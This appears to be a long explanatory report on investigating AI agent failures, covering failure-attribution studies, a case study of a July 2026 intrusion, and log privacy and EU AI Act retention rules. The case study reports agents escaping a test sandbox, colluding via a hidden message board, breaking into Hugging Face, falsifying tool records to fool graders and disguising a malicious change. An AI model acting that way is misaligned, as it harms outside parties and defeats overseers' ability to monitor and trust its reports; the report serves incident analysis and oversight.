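Replay is better suited to testing a repair than to establishing what happened. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records a run at every point where it depends on something unpredictable, such as a model call, then replays some of those points from the record and runs the others live with new code. For the double refund, a developer could replay the model's two requests and check that the repaired harness sends the same idempotency key with both. On six recorded failures, such tests failed on the faulty code and passed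 on the repaired code every time, though the benchmark is small and its model calls were simulated.

### How well people and models find the cause

Experts need a lot of time to diagnose a failure from logs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

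Better tools help people answer at least some questions about a run. In the *AgentStepper* study, students and doctoral candidates had 12 minutes to find a bug from an agent's run. They succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with ordinary logs and 6 of 10 with the AgentStepper debugger. The debugger made little difference on general questions about what an agent did, with median scores of 67% and 64%. Yan and colleagues report that a visual trace helped people understand runs and diagnose errors better than conventional logs did.

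Models did badly on the first such tests. The best methods Zhang and colleagues tried identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asked models to both locate and classify 841 labelled errors in 148 OpenTelemetry traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Results in 2026 are better but still far from reliable. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read failed runs one step at a time and named the right step in about 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the data. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that first filters out irrelevant details, and reports that it named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

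Failures are much easier to locate when the trace contains more detail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, gave models 220 failed runs with full records of what each component received and produced. The models identified the component responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, they did so in only 54% and 17% of cases. Letting the models rerun parts of the system raised accuracy on the step only to 33.3%. Having the inputs and system description therefore helped far more than rerunning did, which is a good argument for content capture. The models also had the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator might not have.

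An automatic diagnosis tool's high score can also be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined runs into which researchers had inserted an error. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Without that training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% of the errors and lost at most 9 points. A company choosing a diagnosis tool should ask how it performs on failures that were not deliberately inserted.

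Which step counts as the cause also depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. For the double refund, that would probably be the model's request for `call_2`, though this is a judgement about a run that never happened. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later component if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. If the company had a checker that approved the second refund without consulting the ledger, they would blame the checker.

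## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what investigators could reconstruct

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit known flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. They escaped the isolated environment and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

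### Three accounts of one intrusion

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It says the company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, map the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face started with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July, a day before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

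A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its count of about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attackers had used. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison praised the timeline's detail but was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agent had left the sandbox it was supposed to stay in (Willison, 2026).

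OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, draws on monitoring alerts, preserved files and the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. A table at the end lists events from 20 April to 20 July, most of them timed to the minute. It includes a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Hugging Face could not have seen.

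The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. It describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, the internal service from which the agents were meant to download software packages.

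| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Logs on a sandbox that the attackers used | Alerts, preserved files, transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts; a copy of the message board |
| Method | AI agents (GLM-5.2) and forensic specialists | Internal investigation, with outside advisers | AI agents (GPT-5.6 Sol), manual checks, interviews with OpenAI researchers |
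| Result | About 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters | A dated chain of events from April to July | About 1,200 agents, more than 70,000 messages and files, some 700 agents in the attack |
| Best suited to show | What the attackers did, step by step | How the agents got out, and what OpenAI noticed when | How the agents cooperated, and their stated reasons |

The totals in the table measure different things. Hugging Face counted actions, while Wijk and colleagues counted messages and files, many of them unrelated to Hugging Face. The message board held about 1.2 million entries because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Counting every entry as a message would give about 17 times the actual number of messages, a larger error of the same kind as counting six refund spans as six refunds.

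The number of attackers was also hard to determine from outside. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular. The requests and credentials that a system receives during an attack may not reveal whether one agent or 700 sent them. The figure of 700 is an estimate by the model GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched OpenAI's transcripts for agents that took part.

### How the evidence came together

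OpenAI had the first piece of evidence two weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

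The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders checked the service's configuration and found a user account, repositories and plugins that nobody had authorised. These changes to the system were evidence of administrator-level access that did not depend on anything an agent had reported. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and brought up a rebuilt version. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board.

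When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to the company's identity systems. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders connected the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. They had still seen no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

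On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used as a staging area. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Together, the credentials, the account and the network name showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same event.

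This join is like matching a ledger entry to a tool call, except that nobody had designed these identifiers to connect two companies' records. A credential works well because it is long and unique, so two companies are very unlikely to find the same one by chance. The join also depended on OpenAI preserving the files in the storage account before removing them.

Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* concludes from the Hugging Face timeline that companies can't see enough of what agents do. OpenAI's chronology only partly supports this. Responders saw the message board on 27 June and the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, so they had useful records before the attack on Hugging Face began. They misjudged what those records meant, and better logging alone would not have fixed this mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight,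 some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Where the accounts agree

The records agree most strongly on the days of the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks Hugging Face's total down into 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Message board traffic also peaked on the 11th, which had about 44% of the actions. The action count comes from a sandbox log that Hugging Face recovered and the traffic count from a service inside OpenAI, so they corroborate each other better than two records from the same harness would. The transcripts similarly support the end date, showing agents losing access on 13 July, when Hugging Face reports that it cut off the attackers.

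The accounts also agree closely on when some individual events happened. OpenAI's table lists an agent sharing Hugging Face credentials on the message board at 09:41 on 10 July, and Wijk and colleagues put the discovery at around 09:40. But OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two, possibly because the agent found two first and more later. The matching times are weaker evidence than they look, because both accounts rely on OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when it wrote its report.

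The start of the attack is less clear. The first action Hugging Face recovered dates from 02:28 on 9 July. OpenAI says agents first ran code at 08:30 that day in an outside sandbox, which they later used to stage the attack. If this is the sandbox whose logs Hugging Face recovered, either OpenAI missed some earlier activity or Hugging Face counted failed attempts and other preparations as actions. An investigator would have to compare the entries for those six hours to find out which.

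Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so a stolen solution would have been of little use.

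I find this explanation more convincing because it fits both the agents' messages to one another and their private reasoning, though it still depends on a model's interpretation of other models' reasoning. Hugging Face had only a record of actions, so it could establish a good deal about what happened but had to infer the purpose.

### Times that nobody had recorded

The transcripts that OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. They therefore looked for places where an agent had seen the real time in the result of a tool call, and estimated the times in between. If messages *a* and *b* have known times, the estimate for message *k* between them is

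t(k) = t(a) + (t(b) − t(a)) · (k − a) / (b − a)

The formula assumes that every message takes equally long. In the double refund, the customer's request is message 1, at 10:00:00.0, and the agent's reply is message 6, at 10:00:36.8. The formula would put message 3, the timeout, at 10:00:14.7, but it arrived at 10:00:32.0 because the agent spent most of the run waiting for a single call. The messages would be in the right order, but their times would be useless for matching the call with a payment in the ledger.

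The method did much better on the real transcripts, where known times were often close together. Wijk and colleagues hid about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. They point out that the test is weighted toward stretches with many known times, so it is weak evidence of accuracy where known times are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions for them, and the estimates for those actions were accurate to within a few minutes.

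OpenAI could look up 20 exact times, so at least some of the times existed in its systems. A complete set of spans, joined to the transcripts, would have made the estimates unnecessary. An error of a few minutes doesn't matter much for showing that the attack grew during 11 July, but it can change which of two agents appears to have made a discovery first. The investigators mention inaccurate times as one possible explanation for a puzzle of that sort.

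### Transcripts that were missing at first

For their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They received about 200 more during the visit, and the full copy of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, in early August, the investigators estimated how much was missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the authors of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts they had covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some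 of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that used the main board.

| Result of searching for the authors of 100 random messages | Messages |
|---|---|
| Agent found, along with the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Agent probably or certainly found, but not the exact action | 6 |
| No agent found | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. This is a good test for any investigation with two overlapping records, because it estimates how much data is missing. However, it can't detect an agent that took part in the attack without using the board. OpenAI had chosen the earlier set by looking for signs of the intrusion, which would have caught some of those agents.

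Some of the missing record was lost when agents' containers, their isolated workspaces, were reset. Each reset wiped recent entries from the agent's transcript and set its memory back to an earlier state. The investigators estimate that the transcripts lost 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they reached the board. Messages on the board survived the resets. One agent found messages under its own name and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. An investigator who read only that agent's transcript would not have known about those messages.

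OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran Artifactory, so the agents could have deleted or changed messages before then. The investigators think this is unlikely to have made a material difference because they found only failed attempts, but they can't rule it out.

### Analysts that were also agents

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. This work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

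GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as a temporary diagnostic. The analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

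The investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also say they could not have covered so much material in the time available without the model. Having a second model from another developer read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check. Hugging Face's analysis happened to have that kind of independence because the commercial models had refused the work.

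### Who set the terms

OpenAI set the period the outside investigation would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions: the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The attack on OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July fell outside that period.

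OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some figures and details of method. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and its comments led to corrections and changes in emphasis and tone.

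These terms are open to criticism because the company under investigation chose the period, supplied the evidence, had a say in the questions and reviewed the result before anyone else could read it. A reader can't check whether a removed passage was important and has to trust what the investigators say about it. METR takes no payment for such work, but OpenAI provided the computing credits for free.

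Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They say they still stand by their substantive claims, that OpenAI answered questions readily and kept supplying more data, and that the investigation sets a strong precedent because the company let them in while its own inquiry was still under way.

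That is a reasonable defence of accepting the terms, since the alternative was probably no outside investigation at all. But it doesn't make the report independent of OpenAI in the way that a bank statement is independent of a refund agent. It is somewhat reassuring that when the investigators showed that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI confirmed the problem with its own test and gave them a nearly complete set. Several of the published findings are also unflattering to OpenAI. But all this happened because OpenAI chose to cooperate, and no rule required it to arrange a third visit.

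### Falsified tool records

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified tool records, all small in scale. The investigators learned this only on their third visit, so they would have missed it if they had stopped after the planned two days. Their search overlooked at least one case they already knew about, which suggests the true share is somewhat higher. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none.

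The agents had a motive to deceive because they believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. OpenAI says the deception was aimed almost entirely at automatic graders rather than people, and the outside investigators found much the same. A company that grades agents on their logs, or lets them believe it does, should expect some of them to shape those logs to get a better grade.

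OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7%, because the investigators believed they were reading the real transcripts that a grader would have used. The two reports may be based on different logs or definitions. It is also possible that nobody altered the log and it accurately preserved a false result, in which case even a hash chain would have remained valid. Neither report establishes which explanation is correct, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

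The intrusion is good evidence for keeping the recorder out of an agent's reach. Many agents edited or deleted the logs they could reach inside their own workspaces, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a different mechanism recorded. The investigators found no case in which an agent successfully changed an earlier entry in its real transcript during the period they covered.

Any record an agent can influence should therefore be checked against one it can't. Ranking records by their independence from the agent is a start, but fields within a single record can differ too. A repository's history is a downstream record, and the service recorded which files changed, but the agent that proposed the malicious change to Hugging Face's code wrote the harmless description that appears there. The outside sandbox was a useful source for Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports that agents had full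 control of the sandbox from which they staged the attack. If the 17,600 actions come from that sandbox's logs, the agents could have altered those logs, and Hugging Face's own server logs would be better evidence wherever the two overlap.

### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI had a model read the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, but it paid less attention to research tests, where the incident began. Its monitors now cover training and evaluation of its most capable models, and they examine the agents' actions as well as their reasoning. OpenAI aims to cover every case in which a model has tools. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI tested it already knowing what to look for.

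A faster alert would not have helped on 27 June, when staff saw the activity and let the run continue, so the new rules for responding may matter more:

- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
- If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
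- OpenAI is building tools that stop a test when nobody responds.

OpenAI is also setting a common minimum standard for monitoring its identity systems, networks and machine-management software, and adding sensors to the machines themselves. Earlier, in the first days of July, it stopped giving new runs an Artifactory credential that many research agents had shared. That should make logs easier to interpret, because the shared credential could not be used to tell which agent had made a request.

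These changes are mostly meant to detect and stop incidents. OpenAI's published plan does not include timestamping every action in the transcripts or giving an outside party a copy of the logs. Investigators could therefore detect the next intrusion sooner but still spend days working out the order of events.

### What METR wants from the next investigation

METR had already published a list of questions that an independent investigation should answer after an AI system misbehaves. This investigation left out three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. OpenAI's report discusses the third, but the outside investigators had no mandate to check what it says.

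Answering the question about other circumstances requires access to the model, which METR also wants investigators to have. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI says that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but a few supervised experiments might have shown whether the agents would have stopped at some point.

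In August, the investigators asked OpenAI for a broader set of transcripts and for enough information about how OpenAI had selected them to verify that the set was nearly complete. On 3 August they offered to continue without this and describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken too long. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI supplied most of what they needed. A company that agreed in advance how to select and export its agents' records could hand them over on the first day of an investigation.

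## Privacy, retention and legal duties to keep logs

An investigator wants the full arguments and results of every tool call, because without them a log may show that the refund tool ran but not who got the money. Those arguments and results often contain customers' names and addresses, passwords and trade secrets, so a detailed log also attracts thieves. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, limits how much personal data a company may keep and for how long. It also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased.

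Erasure is hard because the same text appears in many places. With content capture on, the order number 1042 is in at least five of the six spans of the double refund, because each model call's input repeats the conversation so far. It is also in the transcript, the backups and any copy an investigator exported.

### Redaction before storage

Redaction removes or masks sensitive text before it is stored, so the original can't be recovered. This works well for passwords and card numbers, which an investigator rarely needs in full. For other text, it can destroy evidence. Suppose an agent makes two refund calls for order 1042, and the company masks every number of four or more digits. The order number becomes `****` in both calls, so nobody can tell a retry from refunds on two different orders. A narrower rule would keep the order number but might miss a password in the middle of a shell command.

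A company can instead replace each name with a consistent label, such as `customer-17`, so an investigator can still follow one person through the records. But someone has to protect the table that matches labels to names. As long as the company has that table, the labelled records remain personal data under the GDPR.

Developers can also redact in the wrong place. OpenTelemetry describes a hook for masking or uploading text, which receives the model's instructions, inputs and outputs. The guidance doesn't cover the separate attributes for a tool's arguments and results, so a name that the hook masks in the messages could remain on the `execute_tool` span. Under the same guidance, the hook should work independently of the content capture settings, so a company that has turned capture off may still be uploading full conversations to another store.

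### Storing only a hash

If a log stores a hash of a tool call's arguments instead of the text, as in Sharif's format, investigators can use the hash to verify a surviving copy but can't recover the text if it has been deleted.

A hash also hides short values badly, because anyone can hash every plausible value and look for a match. Suppose an intruder knows the format of the refund arguments, that order numbers have up to four digits, and that refunds never exceed 500 euros. With 10,000 possible orders and 50,000 possible amounts in cents, there are 500 million combinations. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so it would find the right one in under a second. Sharif's sample log illustrates the problem, because the hash it gives for the input to a sanctions check begins `9f86d081884c7d65`, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test".

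The usual remedy is to add a long random value, called a *salt*, to the text before hashing it:

stored value = H(salt ‖ arguments)

The company keeps the salt with the original text and deletes both together, which makes guessing the text from its hash impractical. But if each call has its own salt, the two refund calls have different hashes even though their arguments are the same, so an investigator can no longer recognise the retry. Using one secret value for the whole log keeps the hashes comparable, but anyone who obtains the secret can start guessing again.

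Hashing the arguments doesn't remove all personal data from a log. The March 2026 version of Sharif's draft requires every error record to include a readable error message, and a payment service could easily put a customer's name in that message.

### Keeping the content in a separate store

A company can keep tool arguments and results in a separate store with stricter access rules, while the log holds the time, the tool, the identifiers and a salted hash of that content. The company can then delete one customer's content without touching the log, and an investigator can use the hash to check that nobody has altered the content that remains. This is probably the best default for most companies.

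Even when sensitive text is kept in a separate store, an administrator with access to that store can delete a disputed text and leave only a broken reference in the log. User identifiers and times in the log can also be personal data, so deleting the text from the store may not satisfy an erasure request. If the collector uploads the text, as OpenTelemetry allows, the text first passes through the tracing system on ordinary spans, and any failure on the way can leave a copy there.

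### Erasing data from a log that nobody can edit

Removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the chain, so Sharif's March version handles erasure with a placeholder called a *tombstone*. The operator destroys the record's content but keeps its identifier, time and original hash. A program checking the chain uses that hash to accept the gap.

The program can't verify that a customer asked for the erasure, so an operator could remove an embarrassing record and give the GDPR as the reason. The tombstone's outcome field is also always "success", so if the operator erased the record of the first refund's timeout, the log would show "success" in its place.

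Encryption avoids the gap. For the double refund, it would work like this:

1. The recorder creates a random key K for the customer and keeps it outside the log.
2. It encrypts the arguments and results with K and writes only the encrypted text to the log.
3. It computes the hash chain over the encrypted text: h(i) = H(h(i − 1), time, tool, E(K, content)).
4. If the customer has a right to erasure, the company destroys K.

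Every hash still matches after step 4, because the log hasn't changed. An investigator can see two refund calls and a timeout, but not the order number or the amount.

To erase data by destroying its encryption key, the company has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups. It also has to know whose data it is encrypting, which is difficult when an agent reads an email that mentions three people. If one key protects the whole email, erasing one person's data erases the evidence about the other two. Destroying a key is an easy way to hide evidence, so the recorder should log each destruction with its reason, and a second person should have to approve it.

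It is disputed whether destroying the key counts as erasure under the GDPR, which doesn't define the term. In favour, the GDPR judges whether data can identify someone by the means anybody is reasonably likely to use, and without the key there may be none. Against this, the encrypted data still exists, the company can't easily prove that no copy of the key survives, and advances in computing may break the encryption, which matters more the longer the company keeps the log. Destroying the key is a sensible precaution, but a company shouldn't assume it ensures compliance and should still delete old logs.

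Despite the right to erasure, a company can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. If the customer and the company are disputing the refund, the company doesn't have to destroy the key while it needs the record for that dispute.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act requires logs only for *high-risk* systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by EU product law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I of the Act). It can also be high-risk because of its use (Annex III), such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness.

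The Act has no separate high-risk category for agents. An agent that screens job applications is probably covered by these rules, but a support agent that issues refunds probably isn't, even if both are built from the same software. A new annex to the Act mentions "agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess whether AI systems comply, and having a code doesn't make an agent high-risk.

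The duties fall on providers and deployers, both defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds a recruitment agent for its own use can be both.

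The Act does not cover purely personal use, or testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. So the logging duties would probably not apply to internal tests of an unreleased model, such as some of the ExploitGym runs behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
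|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, in designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The six months are a minimum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the period must suit the system's intended purpose, so it may have to be longer. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions that already have to document their internal governance keep the logs as part of that documentation. The duty covers only logs "under their control", so if an agent's web search runs on a model provider's servers and the deployer receives no log of it, the deployer has no log of that search to keep.

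Some guides attribute the six months to Article 12, among them Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* and the March version of Sharif's draft. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* contains no retention period. It requires logs that help people to:

- notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- monitor the system after it reaches the market
- monitor its operation, which is the deployer's job

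Article 12 doesn't specify which fields would achieve this. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* advises working them out from the system's risk assessment and intended purpose. For a recruitment agent, a trace with only names and times probably wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't show that the agent was rejecting qualified applicants.

The articles do not require OpenTelemetry or hash chains. Nor does Article 12(2) require logging to follow recognised standards, although Sharif claims in the March version that it does. An ordinary application log could comply if it recorded the required events, even if an administrator could edit it. A company that wants to rely on its log in a dispute will need to do more than the Act requires.

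The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Sharif's March version states that the Act doesn't require anyone to retain personal data, which is wrong for these systems, since a matching face and the name of the person who checked it are both personal data.

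### When the duties begin

For Annex III systems, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, until an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed the date a few days beforehand. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Many pages still give the old date, including *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

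The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include all three logging articles. They now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III)
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of EU product law (Annex I)

Legislators delayed the date because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The old date persists partly because it is still the Act's general starting date.

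A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without any duty under the Act to keep logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers change agents often, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, so few companies should rely on this exemption for long.

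### How long to keep the records

Suppose the double refund happened on 1 March and the company keeps its logs for 180 days. It deletes that day's logs on 28 August. An accountant notices the extra 40 euros on 17 September, 200 days after the refund. The ledger still shows two payments, but the company no longer has the logs that could connect them to the agent.

A 180-day setting would also break the six-month rule for a high-risk system, because six months last 181 to 184 days. Even a company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have lost them before the accountant noticed anything.

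If the fault is still happening, the company can examine newer cases. On 17 September, its oldest logs would date from 21 March. It could find out how the agent pays twice, but perhaps not when the fault began or which software update caused it.

To examine a problem, a company needs

R ≥ D + P

where R is how long it keeps the logs, D is the time from the action to the discovery, and P is the time it takes to stop automatic deletion. If discovery takes 200 days and stopping deletion takes another 14, the company needs at least 214 days. Sharif's March version recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, to allow for audits and investigations, and 6 months for others. A refund agent isn't likely to be high-risk, but the shorter period would have been too short here.

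Keeping everything for years would solve this but would conflict with the GDPR, which allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs it. A reasonable compromise for the refund agent would be to keep the full arguments and results for a year, and the times, tool names and call identifiers for longer. If someone complains about a run, the company should keep its records, and any keys needed to read them, until the case closes.

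Once the content is deleted, what an investigator can verify depends on how the company hashed it. If the hash was unsalted, the investigator could take the order number and amount from the ledger, hash them in the log's format and confirm that `call_1` asked for that refund. If the company had used a salt and deleted it along with the content, the investigator couldn't do this. But anyone with the log can test guesses against an unsalted hash in the same way, so it protects the customer poorly. The company has to decide whether privacy or later verification matters more for each kind of data.

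The IAPP points out that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can check by picking an agent run from five months ago and asking someone to find its records.
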